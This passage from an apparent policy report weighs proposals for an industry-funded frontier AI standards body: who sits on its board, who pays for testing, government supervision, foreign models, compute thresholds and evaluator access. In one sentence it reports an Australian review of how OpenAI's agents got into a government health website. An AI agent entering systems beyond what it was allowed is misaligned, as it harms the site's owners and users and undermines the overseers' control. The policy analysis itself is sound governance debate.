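Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Gomez says everyone accepts the need for guardrails: "The dispute is over who writes them". Cohere has since signed the Paris call, which commits it to some independent testing, so it does not seem to oppose safety rules in general.

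Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic researchers whose models are not at the frontier. The exemption would spare them the cost of testing, but it does not answer Gomez's objection, because an exempt company may have no say in rules it will face if it grows. Hassabis did offer open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas would go further and include start-ups that train frontier models. Under Thomas's proposal, member companies would elect the industry's representatives, so no company would have a seat of its own once membership had grown. Independent board members would outnumber the industry's representatives by two or three, and a government supervisor would decide which companies had to join.

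Charging developers for tests would burden small companies more, relative to their revenue. A $5 million test would take 5% of revenue from a company with sales of $100 million, but 0.025% from one with sales of $20 billion. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. With a levy of 0.1%, a developer that spent $10 billion on computing would pay $10 million, and one that spent $50 million would pay $50,000.

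### Does it need a government above it?

In the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler considers how to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules instead of voluntary standards.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues instead for independent standards and audits, without a regulator under White House control. This argument has some force. Thomas points out that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be better protected from politics than a public one.

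The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, explains that Congress generally cannot give private bodies power over unwilling firms without close government supervision. That supervision adds approvals and appeals, which bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A purely voluntary authority avoids this problem only because it cannot bind firms that refuse to join. Another Cato article notes that writing rules, auditing and punishing raise different constitutional questions, so Congress could supervise some of these jobs more closely than others.

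INPO's history suggests a compromise in which the AI authority stays private, as INPO did, but reports its worst findings to a public body with the power to stop dangerous work.

### What about models from abroad?

Hassabis wants the same tests for every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body could compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. The only incentive ITPro finds in the proposal is access to the American market. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

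Thomas would forbid American cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign model until the authority had certified it. A public register would list the open-weight models that had passed. These measures could work well for businesses, which Thomas says account for most use, but they would do little about an attacker who downloads a model privately.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects American allies, too, to be reluctant to accept standards from a US body that AI companies fund, and recommends reserving seats for their governments. Some allies are making their own plans. In November, Australia's government released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into one of its health websites, and announced a regulator for frontier AI with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that there was no draft law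 or starting date. Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, backed principles that King Charles launched on 4 December. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says these are not meant to shape future regulation.

The most practical way to extend the authority's reach may be for countries to recognise one another's tests. Google has proposed this as a long-term solution. A developer would then have a reason to pass the tests even if it sold little in the United States.

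### Can standards keep up with the models?

Any rule about who must join can go out of date quickly. Thomas would start with models whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful now reach. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that such thresholds miss some capable models because developers can improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or use other software. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, might in this way match the ability of a model trained at the threshold.

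Thomas expects this problem. He wants the supervisor to replace the threshold with a test of ability and to add individual companies that are plainly avoiding the rules. Hassabis would update the tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. A test could still be three months old when a new model arrived, and it would provide little information about abilities that users later added with other software.

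The Council on Foreign Relations recommends certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. Procedures change more slowly than models, but certifying them had no detectable effect under Responsible Care, so the authority would also need to track incidents.

### Changes that would raise the lowest scores

| Condition and score | Change | Who would have to act |
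|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, 0 | Federal agencies buy models only from developers that meet the standards, and cloud providers separately adopt a similar rule | The president or Congress, and each cloud provider |
| Hazards, 0 | Neutral funders pay for the standards, and developers publish incident rates along with how much testing they did | The authority, outside funders and developers |
| Inspectors, 1 | The authority chooses and pays the evaluators, who can also see models that a company uses only internally | Developers |
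| Backstop, 1 | Evaluators send serious findings directly to a public body that can stop dangerous work | Congress, which would have to create the power |

Developers could improve inspection fastest because they need nobody's permission. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators with access to every leading developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and some of their findings would be dangerous to publish. The council therefore recommends three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential reports for the developer, and classified details for the government.

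Its proposal to keep industry money out of standard-setting conflicts with the companies' plan and, to a lesser degree, with Thomas's levy. Somebody else would have to pay for good engineers, who Thomas estimates would cost about $1 million a year each. The council would still let the industry pay for shared testing tools, which may be the larger expense.

A gatekeeper could start work before Congress acts. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect the developers from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve the standards, and federal agencies would then require the AI they buy to meet them. This would give developers a commercial reason to comply, though one with few government customers could still refuse.
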